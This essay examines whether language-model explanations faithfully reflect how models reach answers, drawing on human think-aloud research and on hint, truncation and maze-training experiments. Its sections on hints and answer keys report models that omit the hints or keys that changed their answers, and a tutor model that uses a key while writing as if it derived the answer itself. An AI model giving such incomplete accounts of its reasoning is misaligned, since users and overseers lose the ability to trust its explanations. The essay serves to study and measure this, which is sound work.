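Test developers have a similar problem, since a student can get the right answer by a method the test was not meant to measure. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* list response processes, meaning how people arrive at their answers, as a source of evidence for measurement validity, according to *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026). Researchers collect such evidence by having students think aloud as they work, then coding what they say against outside criteria. Timing can also help, since a student who answers a long problem in three seconds probably didn't work through it.

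People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than on a memory of what actually caused it.

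They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported using the hint, even after persistent questioning.

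Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that accuracy depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are attending to during a task, but if a researcher later asks about something they never attended to, they have to guess. In Maier's experiment, the people who didn't mention the hint had all described the solution as coming in a single step. In a card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports made during a decision gave more insight into its steps than reports made afterwards.

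Nisbett and Wilson's warning applies more easily to chatbots than Ericsson and Simon's reassurance does. Language models learn from many human explanations, so a model can write a plausible one for an answer it reached in another way. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it as it continues writing. But Ericsson and Simon trust people's concurrent reports because of a theory of human short-term memory, in which people can put into words whatever they are attending to, and no comparable theory supports trusting a model's text.

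The practice of checking reports against outside evidence does carry over from educational assessment to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues had four models solve fraction problems and label each step with the skill it used, then checked these labels against an expert list of the skills each problem requires. The average overlap was 0.81, compared with 0.88 when the models listed the skills for all the problems without solving them. Even a perfect match would show only that the written solution uses the expected skills. To learn whether the model relied on something, an evaluator has to change that thing and see whether the answer changes.

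### Adding a hint

Researchers have adapted Maier's method to language models. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

The best-known early results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

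Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

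DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the test for acknowledgment was broader.

These rates come from the models' chains of thought, which users often can't see. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who rates only the reply could therefore miss an influence that appears in the chain of thought.

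Hint experiments also need a reliable rater, because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%, adding a panel of three models for the unclear cases gave 82.6%, and using Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%.

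When the hint was a professor's opinion, kappa between the last two methods was only 0.06. They disagreed on 885 cases, and Claude was the stricter rater in 883 of them. Claude required the model to have relied on the hint, while a passing mention was usually enough for the other method. Changing the method also moved one model from first place to seventh. No person labelled a sample of the cases, so the study can't show which rate is closest to the truth.

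### Adding the correct answer

Hints towards wrong answers tend to produce bad arguments, which a rater might catch anyway. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie instead added the correct answer to the prompt, presented as the user's guess. They gave 450 questions on arithmetic, science and general facts to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they examined 30 cases where the guess changed a wrong answer to the correct one.

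The published percentages imply the following counts for the 180 explanations.

| Explanation | Number | Could a rater find the problem by reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the guess | 7 | There is no omission to find |
| Omits the guess, with an invalid argument | 86 | Yes, the argument is invalid |
| Omits the guess, with a valid argument | 87 | No |

Two perfect raters would pass the 87 explanations in the last row, and they would be correct if the rubric covered only validity. But each explanation leaves out the information that changed the answer.

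Even when an explanation omits the guess, the argument it states may have played a part. The guess may have prompted the model to try a different approach, which led to the answer as described. One author labelled all the explanations, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. Richards and colleagues say that their experiment can't estimate how often such omissions occur when nobody has added the answer.

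The models in this experiment omitted the guess far more often than Young's models omitted hints. One reason may be that the guess was helpful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Cutting the explanation short

Another test is to stop the model partway through its explanation and make it answer immediately. If it gives the same answer after the first tenth as after the whole text, the model probably didn't need the rest to reach it. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions.

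In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that this test can mislead when the model has access to an answer key, as an AI tutor often does. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, explain 1,000 school mathematics problems with and without the key, then cut each explanation at several points and asked for the answer.

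| What the model could see when it had to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Problem and key, no explanation | 99.8% |
| Problem, key and first 10% of the explanation | 99.7% |
| Problem and first 10% of the same explanation, key removed | 12.6% |
| Problem and first 10% of an explanation written without the key | 11.3% |

The model was reading the answer from the key, so it appeared to have the answer from the start of its explanation, even though the opening contained almost no extra information. An evaluator who uses this test should therefore remove every other source of the answer first.

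The model did use the key, though. When Shen and colleagues gave it a false key that was always one too high, accuracy fell to 61.3%, from 78.2% without a key. Of the 387 wrong answers, 272 matched the false key. A key can therefore influence a model that writes explanations as well as one that rates them.

The truncation test barely distinguished explanations written with the correct key from those written without it when both ended in the right answer and the key was hidden. The experiment used one small model that was instructed to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem, so the results don't show how often tutors hide their use of a key without such instructions.

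*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can differ between tasks and models. A model that passes a hint test has mentioned one influence that the researcher chose, but its explanation may still omit others.

### Training on irrelevant reasoning

Kambhampati's group used mazes to study wrong and irrelevant reasoning text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search procedure, and the route. For another model, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so each record described a search of the wrong maze. A program then checked every step the trained models wrote.

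| Text before the route in training | Mazes solved | Valid records among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | None written |
| Record for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a record helped a great deal, but it helped just as much when the record had nothing to do with the maze. On a second type of maze, the model trained on swapped records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records.

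Further training that rewarded correct routes did not reliably improve the records. The model trained on correct records of the second type of maze went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of the text was also a poor substitute for the timing evidence that test developers use. For one model, the rank correlation between text length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on the type of maze it had trained on, but only 0.02 on the other type.

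*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for question answering, where training on incorrect reasoning worked better than training on correct reasoning. The reasoning that users found easiest to understand did not produce comparable accuracy either.

These experiments show that reasoning text can improve a model's answer without meaning what it appears to mean. They do not show that a commercial chatbot's explanations are irrelevant to its answers. The researchers deliberately trained the maze models to write irrelevant text, while commercial models learn from much text in which the reasoning supports the conclusion. The experiments also concern text written before the answer, and a model may write its explanation for the user separately.

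### When faithfulness matters

Faithfulness matters most when someone uses an explanation to predict what the model will do next. A chatbot that really turns subtraction of a negative number into addition should also get (-5) - (-8) right, but one that only memorized the answer -3 may not. This difference affects the step in Kane's chain of claims from test questions to the questions pupils will ask.

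Faithfulness also matters when people need to know the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could hide that the prediction depended on something the judge would reject. They suggest asking whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input, since no explanation of a complex model is likely to be completely faithful.

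A reader who needs a sound argument often doesn't need faithfulness. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and it is still a proof even if the model guessed the result. A pupil can also learn the correct rule from a valid explanation of (-8) - (-5), however the chatbot got -3. But the pupil's school has to decide whether to let the chatbot teach unsupervised, so it needs to know how the chatbot handles other sums. It can find out more reliably by testing the chatbot on those sums than by rating the first explanation again.
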